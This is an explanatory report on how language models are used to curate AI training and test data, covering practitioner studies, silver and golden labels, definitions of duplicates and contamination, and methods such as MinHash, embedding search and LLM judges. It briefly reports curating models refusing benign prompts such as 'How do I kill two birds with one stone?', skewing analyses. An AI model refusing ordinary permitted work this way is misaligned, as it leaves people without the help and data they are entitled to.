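# Using language models to curate AI training and test data: summaries, duplicates, categories and rater diversity

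## What data curation involves and how language models came to do it

Data curation is the work of choosing, cleaning, labelling and describing the items in a dataset before anyone uses it. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can have hundreds of millions of items to curate, mostly pieces of text. People long did this work by reading samples and writing small programs, but since about 2024 they have passed a growing share of it to language models. Staff show a model some of the data and ask what is in it, which items repeat each other, or which category an item belongs to. A *curating model* is a language model used this way, as distinct from the model the developer is training or testing. A curating model acts as a *judge* when it gives a verdict on a single item or pair of items.

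### The data and the basic measures

Developers curate data for three purposes. *Pre-training data* is the huge collection of web pages, books and other text from which a model first learns to predict the next word. *Fine-tuning data* is much smaller and more specialised. It turns the pre-trained model into something like a chatbot, and a typical item pairs a request ("Shorten this email to two sentences") with a good reply. *Evaluation data* is used to test the result. An item might contain the question "What is 17 × 23?" and the answer 391. An evaluation set that many developers share is called a *benchmark*. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) drew up a similar list at Google in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, and also counted a model's outputs and its conversations with users as material for evaluation.

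How much harm a flaw does depends on the dataset it is in. One spam page among hundreds of millions of pre-training documents does little harm, but one bad reply in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand does more. In a hundred-question test, a question that appears five times counts five times in the score.

A *prompt* is the text someone gives to a model, such as the email request above. A *rater* is a person a developer pays or recruits to write, score or compare responses. One rater may prefer the briefer of two shortened versions of the email and another the more polite one, so it matters who the raters are and how much they differ.

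To compare texts, a computer usually starts with an *embedding* of each one, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by *cosine similarity*, which treats each list as an arrow. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it gives 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

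*Precision* and *recall* describe how well a detector works. Suppose a dataset holds 100 pairs of duplicate prompts and a judge flags 80 pairs, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of duplicate pairs that it found, is 60/100, or 60%.

### Google, 2023 to 2024

*The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how language models came to be used in data curation. It studied staff at one company, Google, through a survey, interviews and a user study.

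The survey went to a random sample of 400 US employees in the second quarter of 2023, and 84 answered. Of these, 60.7% rarely or never used tools based on language models for development tasks, 29.8% used them sometimes, and 2.4% used them most or all of the time. Those who used them mainly wanted code completion or brainstorming. Distrust explains some of the low use, since about a quarter of respondents had mild or strong reservations about the tools. But Google was also restricting generative AI internally at the time, and some respondents gave that as a reason, so the low use partly reflects company policy.

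Between November 2023 and January 2024 the researchers interviewed ten people: six who worked directly with text datasets and four who built tools for them. All ten named data quality as their biggest challenge and inspected data by scrolling through a spreadsheet. One described the method as "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Seven also wrote their own analyses in Python notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. The researchers also ran two pilot interviews, and only one of the twelve people in total regularly used a language model for this work. In the earlier paper on the same interviews, Qian and colleagues reported that model developers assumed the data team had fixed everything and looked at their training data only if the trained model behaved oddly.

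Later in 2024, with the restrictions relaxed, the researchers built two simple tools and watched twelve practitioners try them in hour-long sessions. The spreadsheet tool added a function that sent a cell's text and an instruction to a language model and put the answer in the next column. The notebook tool did the same for a whole table, could restrict answers to a fixed form such as yes or no, and also let users ask questions about the entire dataset. Each participant got 100 entries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Several typed questions such as "What are the key themes in the dataset?" into the spreadsheet, not realising that the model had access to only one cell.

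Three of the twelve worked on foundation models, curating data for training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The questions that they put to a language model, or expected to put, fall into four kinds:

- "Which topics are extremely prevalent in this dataset?"
- "Are these prompts duplicates or near-duplicates?"
- "How diverse are the responses generated by raters?"
- Given ten categories, such as science, factuality and writing, which of them fit this prompt?

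Qian and colleagues list current and anticipated uses together, so their table doesn't show which of these questions staff were already asking and which they only thought would be useful. They put the questions about duplicates and diversity under *distributional analysis*, which describes a dataset as a whole by how common, repeated and varied its items are.

How a person would check the answer matters more in practice. A verdict on one pair of prompts, or on the category of one prompt, is easy to check by reading, at least for a sample. Even so, a sample can contain many errors, and people can disagree about the right label. A claim that medical questions dominate the dataset is harder to check because someone has to count, and a model that has read the whole dataset in a single query may not have counted anything. Qian and colleagues raised a related worry about the models of the time,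 which tended to neglect material in the middle of a long input.

### Asking for the summary first

Before language models, practitioners labelled individual texts, by hand or with wordlists and search patterns, and then added up the labels to find trends. The wordlists missed typos, acronyms and synonyms. Practitioners also often measured a proxy for what they cared about. One participant wanted to know whether users' prompts were open-ended but had no direct way to measure that, so they counted the words in each prompt, assuming that short prompts tend to be closed questions.

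With a language model, the participant can ask whether a prompt is open-ended. Analysis can also start from a summary instead of individual items. One team that studies customer feedback used to label each comment and chart the totals. It now starts with a generated summary of the main themes, then looks in the raw comments for evidence that the themes are real. Qian and colleagues call this a shift from bottom-up to top-down analysis. Under the new approach, many items will never be read.

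Language models are attractive for this work because they are fast. An experienced survey analyst estimated that sorting 75 free-text answers into themes took 45 minutes, or about 100 an hour. Another participant, whose main bottleneck was human rating, wanted a model that could do more than 500 an hour, which the researchers thought was well within reach even then. A policy expert hoped to spend less time raising a classifier's precision and recall from 80% to 90%. For 1,000 posts that actually break a rule, that improvement cuts misses and false alarms from 200 to 100 each, which matters a good deal to a team that has to review every flag.

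The drawback is harder to measure. When people worked from the items upwards, they had to read some of them. The analyst who had moved to summaries caught a bad one because it contained strange words, which the analyst knew were wrong from having read so much of the underlying data. For a new team that goes straight to the model, the analyst warned, "there's a risk that you don't know when things are off." This seems the most serious reservation in the study. Most other errors of a curating model are tolerable as long as somebody on the team knows the data well enough to notice them, but people who start with summaries skip the reading that would give them that knowledge.

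### Golden, silver and super-golden datasets

For years, developers trusted only *golden datasets*, which are labeled by human experts, for training and testing. The Google participants described two additions: *silver datasets*, labeled mainly by a language model, and *super-golden datasets*, whose labels have been agreed on by a mixed group of product managers, policy makers and engineers.

One policy expert said their team had hundreds of millions of items and would never run a language model over all of them. A classifier that needed less compute labelled most of the items. The language model labelled the high-traffic ones, where a mistake would reach many people, and these "silver" labels were better than the classifier's. Human raters still produced a golden set.

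Super-golden data exists because ordinary rater labels cannot show whether a model is better than the raters. If a language model and a human rater disagree about whether a comment is hate speech, and the rater's label is the reference, the model is marked wrong even when it is right. Deciding which of them is right takes a higher authority, and the process is slow. One engineer said that it "takes a long time to label even 500 examples," and the researchers estimated that the work takes weeks. If a model gets 90% of 500 examples right, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so 500 examples can be enough to identify a poor labeller but are often too few to rank two good ones.

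The participants could not say with much confidence whether the models were accurate. The survey analyst's team had compared model labels with human ones and found that people agreed slightly more with each other than with the model. But agreement was only 60% to 70%, so the analyst concluded that the human labels had not been very accurate to begin with. Another participant found that language models ranked near the top of the raters for agreement. Qian and colleagues caution that a model's agreement may partly come from its consistency with itself, which is possible even if it makes the same mistake every time.

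Other reservations were more specific. One participant would never use a model's quotations from the data as examples, because the model might have made them up, and looked up the originals instead. Another would use a language model only where no other signal existed, and would not let it replace a well-tested safety classifier. Models also sometimes refused to answer, as one did during the sessions when given the prompt "How do I kill two birds with one stone?" Such refusals skew the analysis by removing sensitive-looking prompts, which are the ones a team needs when assembling a safety test.

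All of this evidence comes from small samples at a single company that builds such models. The three groups also differed. The survey drew on a random cross-section of employees and asked about development work in general, while the user study recruited people who work with text data, partly through referrals from colleagues. The contrast between 2023 and 2024 therefore overstates how fast any one group changed. The participants were commenting on tools their interviewers had built, which used a model of the Gemini 1.5 Pro generation that newer models have long since overtaken. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM Adoption in Data Curation Workflows*, the shorter published version of the user study, that it left out crowd workers and people who handle specialised data such as medical records. The study is good evidence of what practitioners want to ask, but weak evidence of how many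 of them ask it, and it gives no evidence of accuracy because nobody measured an error rate.

### Practice since the Google study

Other organisations were using language models in similar ways to Google at roughly the same time. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 practitioners and experts from 14 organisations in the United States between May and August 2024. They found that practitioners used language models at nearly every stage of development, including to generate training examples, write test cases and score outputs. In one organisation, dozens of teams ran evaluations every week, and human reviewers could not have kept up with the scoring.

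Methods for checking the data had not kept up either. Most of the practitioners validated model-made data by "eyeballing" it, much as the Google staff did with their spreadsheets. One was building test prompts about many social and cultural identities and found that every response was about tacos, because a single example that mentioned Mexican food had affected all the instructions. Eyeballing caught that error but could miss subtler distortions. Another team kept the labels for which the model reported over 90% confidence, a method that the participant admitted was circular. Refusals also disrupted testing. When the model under test declined to produce a stereotype, the model meant to probe it replied with praise, and the test made no progress.

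Use has certainly grown since, although no one seems to have repeated the Google survey. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). They reported using Claude, the company's model, in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to it. The survey covers mostly programming, at a different company, and relies on people's own estimates, so its results and Google's 60.7% should not be read as a trend.

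It is now common to combine silver labels with a smaller amount of human checking. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) describes an internal evaluation set at the software company Atlassian for which GPT-4o labelled most of the data, a model acting as judge rated the labels, and human experts reviewed a subset of the low-confidence ones. This saves expert time but gives little protection against labels that are confident but wrong. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how researchers report on their human raters, used a safer method. It used a language model to extract the details from 1,603 papers and kept a separate set of human-adjudicated papers only to measure how well the model did.

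In both cases people check labels more than they write them. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system that divides the work this way, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it is already there. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a process at Microsoft in which experts criticise candidate answers or vote between them instead of writing any reference answers. A language model then revises both the answers and the scoring rules accordingly.

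Even the golden tier is not purely human. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on the contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, in projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. The rules forbid them to use AI. Two contractors told Cox that colleagues had lost their jobs for using it, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught." Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. These few anonymous accounts do not show how common these practices are, but a developer who treats human labels as the reference has to ask how many came from a model or from someone who was not reading.

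Reuse spreads curation choices beyond the team that made them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work with datasets of hostile prompts for testing safety. Ten of them reused other people's datasets, and it was common to use a dataset without revising it. When the researchers searched for such datasets to find interviewees, many of the lower-ranked results were copies of higher-ranked ones.

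The largest change since 2024 is that language models have begun to run the whole curation loop instead of answering one question at a time. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 image-and-text examples and told them to choose 10,000 for fine-tuning a fixed model. Over ten rounds, an agent could inspect the data, write a selection rule and see how the resulting model scored. Random selection gave an average score of 31.9, two published selection methods gave 33.3 and 33.2, and the best agent, Claude Code, reached 33.7. Training on the full pool gave 37.1.

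The agents achieved this with little research. In one session that Kang and colleagues describe step by step, only two of the ten attempts tried a new kind of rule, and half were shallow adjustments, such as taking a few hundred more examples from one source (these labels, too, came from a language model). Results improved once the instructions required the agent to cite and adapt a published method at every step, and the agent then beat the published methods with a tenth of their data.

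Cost still determines which pre-training curation tasks go to language models. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (March 2026) reports that conventional tools and scripts do the vast majority of curation of existing sources, and it lists invented content and the expense of processing large corpora among the obstacles to using models. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) got around the expense by having an agent write selection programs instead of reading documents. Small classifiers and simple statistics described each of the pool's 553 million documents by topic, format, length, repetitiveness and predictability, and a large language model annotated only a subset for factual and reasoning errors. This division of labour is close to the one that the Google policy expert had described two years before.

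The agents produced 1,200 candidate programs, and the best of them beat several established filtering methods. Their lead over random sampling was slight, perhaps because NVIDIA had already curated the pool. At the largest model size, the better of the two winning programs scored 0.273 on 22 standard tasks, against 0.261 for random sampling, but random sampling did marginally better at predicting held-out text. Neither winning program used the language model's annotations.

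## What counts as a duplicate

One question that Google practitioners asked a language model, or expected to ask, was "Are these prompts duplicates or near-duplicates?" Texts can repeat each other in several ways, so the person asking has to define these terms before anyone can judge how well a model answers.

Two items are *exact duplicates* if their text is the same apart from formatting, such as spacing. They are *near-duplicates* if their wording is almost the same, as when two websites publish the same news story under different headlines. They are *semantic duplicates* if they pose the same task, or give the same information, in different words.

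Near-duplicates are common on the web. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that they made up 3.04% of the training examples in C4, a public collection of web pages, and 13.63% in a collection of news articles, but only 0.39% in a collection drawn from Wikipedia. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 members.

Items that only share a topic are not duplicates in any of these senses. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), a study of repetition in web data, gives the example of photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks. The photographs are easy to tell apart, but a model already trained on thousands like them learns little from one more. The paper calls such pairs semantically redundant. It uses "semantic duplicates" for closer pairs, such as two crops of one photograph or two sentences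 that differ only in a few synonyms.

Pages that share a template are harder to classify. The AI company Zyphra found a group of about a million duplicates in DCLM, another public collection of web text. Its example from the group is a form with the questions "Is safe? Is scam?", a safety score and voting buttons. Presumably each page covers a different website. These pages are copies for a model that is learning English, but someone who wants to know whether a particular site is safe needs only the small part that varies.

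### Measuring shared wording

The usual measure of shared wording is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. It is 0 if they have no word in common and 1 if they use exactly the same words. Take three questions:

- A: "How many days are in a leap year?"
- B: "What is the number of days in a leap year?"
- C: "How many days are in a lunar year?"

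A and B share five words (days, in, a, leap, year) out of 13, so their similarity is 5/13, or 0.38. A and C share seven out of nine, so theirs is 7/9, or 0.78. But A and B have the same answer, 366, while the answer to C is about 354. Any threshold low enough to match A with B also matches A with C. Counting pairs of adjacent words instead of single words doesn't help, since the similarities become 3/13 (0.23) for A and B and 5/9 (0.56) for A and C.

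Jaccard similarity works better on long texts. If two web pages have 1,000 distinct words each and differ in one of them, their similarity is 999/1,001, and pages that similar are nearly always copies. With a threshold of 0.8, a program would match those pages but neither pair of questions. It can miss long duplicates too. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning pre-training data, reports that a page can change just enough between collection dates for the similarity of its two versions to fall below the threshold. The pipeline therefore makes a second pass that compares embeddings.

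Comparing embeddings comes closer to comparing meaning, but what counts as "the same" still depends on the threshold. Abbas and colleagues call two images duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 1 − ε, for a small ε that they choose. With ε at 0.00095, 30% of the images in a collection of 440 million had a duplicate, and with ε at 0.03, 50% did. As ε grows further, the matches increasingly include different photographs of similar things.

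### Hard cases

A translation has the same meaning as the original but may share none of its words. "Wie viele Tage hat ein Schaltjahr?" is question A in German, and its Jaccard similarity to A is 0. The two are duplicates in a test of general knowledge, but not in a test of how well a model handles German, where the language is part of what the item tests.

Changing the numbers in a maths problem, by contrast, keeps most of the wording but changes the answer. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives a pair from GSM-8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. In the test item, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training item, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages.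 The steps are the same (double and halve the later age, then subtract the years in between), but the answers are 50 and 47. A model could therefore solve Emil's problem if it had learned the steps from Diane's, but not if it had only memorised "47". The paper concludes that *contamination*, the presence of test items or their duplicates in training data, is hard to define precisely.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Under this definition, one item can duplicate another without the reverse being true. For example, a program that lists all the elements two lists share also shows whether they share any, but a program that answers only yes or no can't identify the shared elements.

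A different difficulty arises when two prompts ask for the same technique for different purposes, as in "I've locked my keys in my car. How do I get in?" and "How do I get into a stranger's car without the keys?" A model that can answer one can answer the other, but a developer would usually want it to help with the first and decline the second. A safety test may include both to check whether it does.

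| Pair | Similar wording? | Same correct response? | Does solving one suffice for the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year question, reworded (A and B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leap year and lunar year (A and C) | Yes | No | No |
| Question and its translation | No | Yes, apart from language | Yes, for a model that knows both languages |
| Maths problem with changed numbers | Usually | No | Yes, if the model learned the method |
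| General problem and a special case | Varies | No | In one direction |
| Request with and without a harmful purpose | Varies | No | For the technique, but not for whether to help |

None of these columns works as a definition by itself. "Same correct response" misses the two age problems, which matter a great deal to anyone worried about contamination. "Solving one suffices" would count the two questions about cars as duplicates. Instructions to a judge must therefore be more specific than "flag duplicates", especially about the cases in the lower half of the table.

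### Why chains of matches go wrong

A relation is *transitive* if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Exact duplication is transitive, but being similar enough to pass a threshold is not. Programs often group items by following chains of matches, so a group can contain two items that are not similar enough to match each other. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017), for example, treats medical notes as points in a network and keeps a link between two notes if their Jaccard similarity reaches a threshold.

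Suppose the threshold is 0.7. "How many days are in a leap year?" matches "How many days are in a lunar year?", which matches "How many days are in a lunar month?", which matches "How many hours are in a lunar month?" Each question differs from the next by one word, which gives the pair a similarity of 0.78. The first and last questions share only five of their 11 distinct words, a similarity of 0.45, but a program that follows the chain puts all four in one group.

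Embeddings have the same problem. If two texts each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a third text that lies midway between them, their similarity to each other is 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81. If they each have a similarity of 0.90 to the third, it is 0.62. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) gives the example of a picture of a cat that turns into a dog through a series of small changes. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the one before, and there is no obvious place to cut the series.

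Some relations, such as being the same restaurant, are transitive, but a matching program's verdicts about them are not. In an example from *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), a study of software that merges records, a program matched two "Sakura Sushi" records, one in Portland and one in Seattle, with the same third record. Grouping records by chains of matches then merged the two, although the program had never compared them directly. If a language model judges prompts two at a time, one wrong "yes" can cause the same failure.

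Such errors also occur in reference data. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) reports a check of about 10,000 pairs from a collection of web documents used as a benchmark for finding duplicates. The check found that chains of matches had produced four false groups of 50 to 60 documents each. A developer who kept one document from each group would have discarded around 200, many of them unlike the one kept.

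Cluster editing, which *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) mentions, can limit the damage by adding and removing links until the matches are consistent. *Entity Resolution in Practice* proposes checking groups against each other before merging them, and stopping a merge if there is a single piece of evidence against it. This requires extra comparisons, but they seem well worth making when the groups are used to choose what to delete.

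### Whether duplication depends on the model

A reader who knows no German wouldn't recognize question A and its translation as the same question. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar is true of language models during training.

They used *gradients*. When a model trains on a document, the training program computes how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, so that the model predicts that document better. The gradient is the list of these adjustments with their signs reversed, which doesn't affect comparisons. If two documents have gradients that point in the same direction, training on the second largely repeats the effect of the first. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, just as it does for embeddings.

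Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 educational web pages and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three had every other letter capitalised, about 5% of the characters replaced, or about 5% of the words missing. In smaller models, the gradients for several kinds of altered page were no closer to the original's than those for an unrelated English page, and some were further away, so language and capitalisation affected the gradients more than meaning did. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer than the unrelated page. The same shift occurred during training. Early on, gradient similarity was barely useful for distinguishing an altered version from an unrelated page, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach a given level of accuracy.

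The trend is convincing, but it shows only that a translation is closer to the original than an unrelated page is. A capable model that has seen the original might still learn something from the translation.

A second experiment, by Kazdan and colleagues, examined how often near-matches occur as a dataset grows. They embedded about 190 million pages and, in samples of 10,000 to 100 million, measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours naturally get closer as a sample grows, and they did so at a predictable rate up to about a million pages, but much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of 44 million model-written documents, this acceleration began at about a tenth of the sample size. The 190 million pages came from a collection that had already been deduplicated, so the near-matches are mostly ones that a search for shared wording had missed. Some may only share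 a topic or template, though, because embeddings do not cleanly separate such pages from restatements.

A simple formula connects the two findings. Suppose that a developer trains on *n* documents that express *K* distinct meanings, all equally often. Let ρ be the average similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting whatever all gradients have in common. The training is then worth about

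*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

independent documents. With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, that comes to 5 million if ρ is 0.1 but only 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5. If ρ rises with capability, as the first experiment suggests, the same dataset is effectively smaller for a better model.

To measure how this affects training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small models did about as well as they would have with almost unlimited fresh data, even when the pool was small. The harm from repetition grew quickly as models got larger. A formula based on pool size and computing power fitted the models' final prediction errors to within 0.77% on average, or 0.90% when the researchers estimated the pool size from nearest-neighbour similarity rather than using the true size.

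This experiment supports the argument less than it first appears to. The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. But an exact repeat has the same gradient as the original in any model. The larger models also trained on more documents, so each one was repeated more often. The results show that repetition does more harm at larger scales, but leave open how much of that harm paraphrases and translations would cause.

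Kazdan and colleagues define two documents as *effective duplicates* for a given model if the similarity of their gradients passes a threshold. A pair can then be distinct for a small model and duplicate for a large one, or distinct at the start of training and duplicate by the end. This is useful to measure, but "redundant" would be a better name for it than "duplicate". Whether the second document adds anything to training depends partly on the model, whereas a translation has the same meaning as the original regardless of the model's size.

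What counts as a duplicate depends on the model. Developers often test a dataset on small models first, and a small model may show no harm from repetition that would impair the full-sized one. Removing duplicates by embedding similarity does not solve this problem, because the result then depends on the embedding model, which may recognise more or fewer paraphrases than the model being trained.

### Choosing a definition to suit the purpose

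A developer who wants to save computing power can use a loose definition, because a few wrong matches among millions of items hardly matter. When Abbas and colleagues removed 37% of their image collection, accuracy on a standard test did not fall. Removing half lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and halved the training time. Repetition is not always wasteful, though. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass over the original collection, which was ten times larger. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found that performance was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, not at the highest.

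When duplicates are removed to limit memorisation, shared wording matters more than shared meaning. A model memorises a text more fully the more copies of it the training data contains, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that this effect grows with model size. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) counts only exact matches, because an attacker wants to recover the text word for word, but acknowledges that an approximate copy can also breach someone's privacy. Exact matching can miss many near-copies. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), these also contribute to memorisation, and 10% of the passages that occur 32 times in The Pile, a large public training collection, have more than 32 further near-copies. Paraphrases are less of a concern for copyrighted prose, but they can still expose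 private details such as a home address, which stays the same when the text around it is paraphrased or translated.

A developer protecting a test needs two definitions of a duplicate. A broad definition is safer for comparing training data with the test. It should cover translations, problems with changed numbers and general problems that contain a test item, because any of these can raise a model's score without the model having the wider ability the test is meant to measure. A wrong match removes only one training example, provided the developer deletes the training copy and keeps the test item, as *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* did. Within the test, a broad definition can do harm. If a judge treats the two questions about cars as duplicates, a model can pass by refusing everything when the developer keeps only the one about a stranger's car, or by answering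 everything when only the one about lost keys is kept.

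## How language models find duplicates

Asking a language model about every pair of prompts in a dataset would take far too long, so developers run faster methods first. Usually, a program removes exact copies by hashing, finds texts with similar wording using MinHash, and searches embeddings for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judges whether each pair returned by the search is a duplicate. Many pipelines omit this last step, including most of those published in 2026.

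### Hashing for exact copies

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and two different texts almost never share one. To remove exact duplicates, a program standardizes the formatting, hashes each prompt and discards any prompt whose code it has already stored. It doesn't compare prompts with each other, so 100,000 prompts need only 100,000 hashes. But changing one letter produces an unrelated code, so hashing finds only exact copies.

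The developer still has to decide what to hash. CuratorKIT, an open-source curation library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), hashes the instruction and response together for ordinary fine-tuning data, so it keeps two items that have the same instruction but different responses. That makes sense for training, where a second good response may be useful, but a developer looking for repeated test questions would need to hash the question alone.

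### MinHash and banding

MinHash is a fast way to estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure step by step. The program splits each text into *shingles*, usually overlapping runs of a few words, then hashes every shingle and keeps only the lowest value. It repeats this with other hash functions, perhaps 100 in all, and the lowest values form the text's *signature*.

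Signatures work because every distinct shingle in the two texts has the same chance of producing the lowest value. The texts' numbers match if the shingle that produces it is in both. The chance of a match is therefore the share of distinct shingles that the texts have in common, which is the Jaccard similarity. With single words as shingles, "How many days are in a leap year?" and its paraphrase have a similarity of 5/13, so about 38 of their 100 numbers should match.

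Comparing every signature with every other would still take too long for a large dataset. *Banding* avoids this. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and puts texts with an identical band into the same bucket. Two texts become a *candidate pair* only if they share a bucket. For texts with similarity *s*, all the numbers in a given band match with probability *s*ʳ, so at least one of the *b* bands matches with probability

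1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

With *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, the two leap-year questions (*s* = 5/13) become a candidate pair about 16% of the time. The leap-year and lunar-year questions (*s* = 7/9), which have different answers, become a candidate pair over 99% of the time.

Smaller bands would catch more paraphrases, but also more dissimilar pairs. With 50 bands of two numbers each, the true paraphrase almost always becomes a candidate, but so do about 40% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.1. The probability of becoming a candidate always rises with *s*, so no choice of *r* and *b* can make the paraphrase more likely to be a candidate than the lunar-year question.

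The method works well for long documents that are actual copies. Bore and colleagues compared the signatures of all 4.5 trillion or so pairs among 3 million web pages, which took five days. IBM's Data Prep Kit, a standard pipeline with banding, took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

The standard method slows down when new documents keep arriving, because the program has to check each batch against buckets that keep growing. On one collection, the IBM pipeline's speed fell from 7,823 documents a second to 139 as the collection grew to 30 million. Bore and colleagues propose FOLD, which stores signatures in a graph that links each document to similar ones. To check a new document, FOLD follows links towards the most similar documents and skips the rest. At 30 million documents, FOLD processed 220 to 551 a second and found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates that the IBM pipeline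 found. The IBM pipeline misses some near-duplicates itself, so these percentages don't measure the share of all near-duplicates that FOLD found.

This kind of search can fail without any visible sign. Bore and colleagues also tried a common graph index with ordinary Jaccard similarity and searched it for documents they had just added. In one test, the index returned the document itself only 4.19% of the time, compared with 98.7% for FOLD in a similar test. Developers can run this check with few resources on any search index, including one for embeddings.

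### Embedding search for candidates

Comparing embeddings is more likely to find paraphrases because embeddings depend less on exact wording. The program computes one embedding per prompt and finds each prompt's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, for example the closest 20. For 100,000 prompts, a graphics chip can compare every pair of embeddings in seconds. Larger collections need an approximate index, like the graph in FOLD, and computing their embeddings takes substantial computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips to embed 260 gigabytes of training text.

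A pipeline can stop here and treat every pair above a similarity threshold as a duplicate, but the right threshold varies with the subject. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, by Yang and colleagues, measured the similarity between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Different questions in abstract algebra have similar embeddings, so a threshold of 0.4 would produce many false matches there. A threshold of 0.8 works better for algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to detect.

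The embedding model matters too. With a model that was not multilingual, Yang and colleagues detected almost none of the questions they had translated into Chinese. A multilingual model found nearly all of them but, at the same threshold, did badly on American history questions reworded in English.

### The judge

The same paper introduced an early form of search-then-judge, the *LLM decontaminator*. For each test item, an embedding search returns the *k* most similar training items. Each of these goes into a prompt template with the test item, and a strong language model, such as GPT-4, outputs true if the two are the same and false if not.

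When Yang and colleagues checked 20,000 coding exercises against HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, they set *k* to 1, so GPT-4 judged 164 pairs instead of 3.28 million. This setting can show how many test problems have a duplicate in the training data, but it finds at most one copy of each. Deleting all the copies requires a larger *k*.

To compare methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 question pairs from three MMLU subjects. In each set, 100 pairs contained a question and a reworded or translated version of it, and the other 100 were random. They scored each method by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The ranges below span the three subjects.

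| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, not multilingual | 0.805 to 0.985 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual | 0.111 to 0.985 | 0.939 to 1 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.940 to 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

For English rewordings in algebra and sociology, the first embedding model scored slightly higher than the judge. But the judge never scored below 0.940, and it needed no threshold. It also produced no false positives, so a score of 0.940 means that it missed about 11 of the 100 duplicates.

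The test was easy, though. Half the pairs were duplicates and half were random, so a judge rarely had to reject a pair as close as the leap-year and lunar-year questions. Real datasets contain far fewer duplicates and many more pairs that are similar but not duplicates.

### Why the judge comes last

One reason to search for candidate pairs first is to reduce the cost of judging. A set of 100,000 prompts makes about 5 billion pairs. If the search returns 20 neighbours per prompt, the judge compares at most 2 million pairs, and fewer when two prompts are on each other's lists. At an assumed hundredth of a cent per comparison, judging every pair would cost about $500,000, and judging only the candidates would cost at most $200.

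But even a free judge should come last, because its flags are more often right when duplicates are common among the pairs it checks. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that semantic duplicates of test items occur in training data at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. At that rate, a judge with 80% recall that wrongly flags 5% of non-duplicate pairs would flag about three real duplicates and 500 false ones in 10,000 pairs, so under 1% of its flags would be right.

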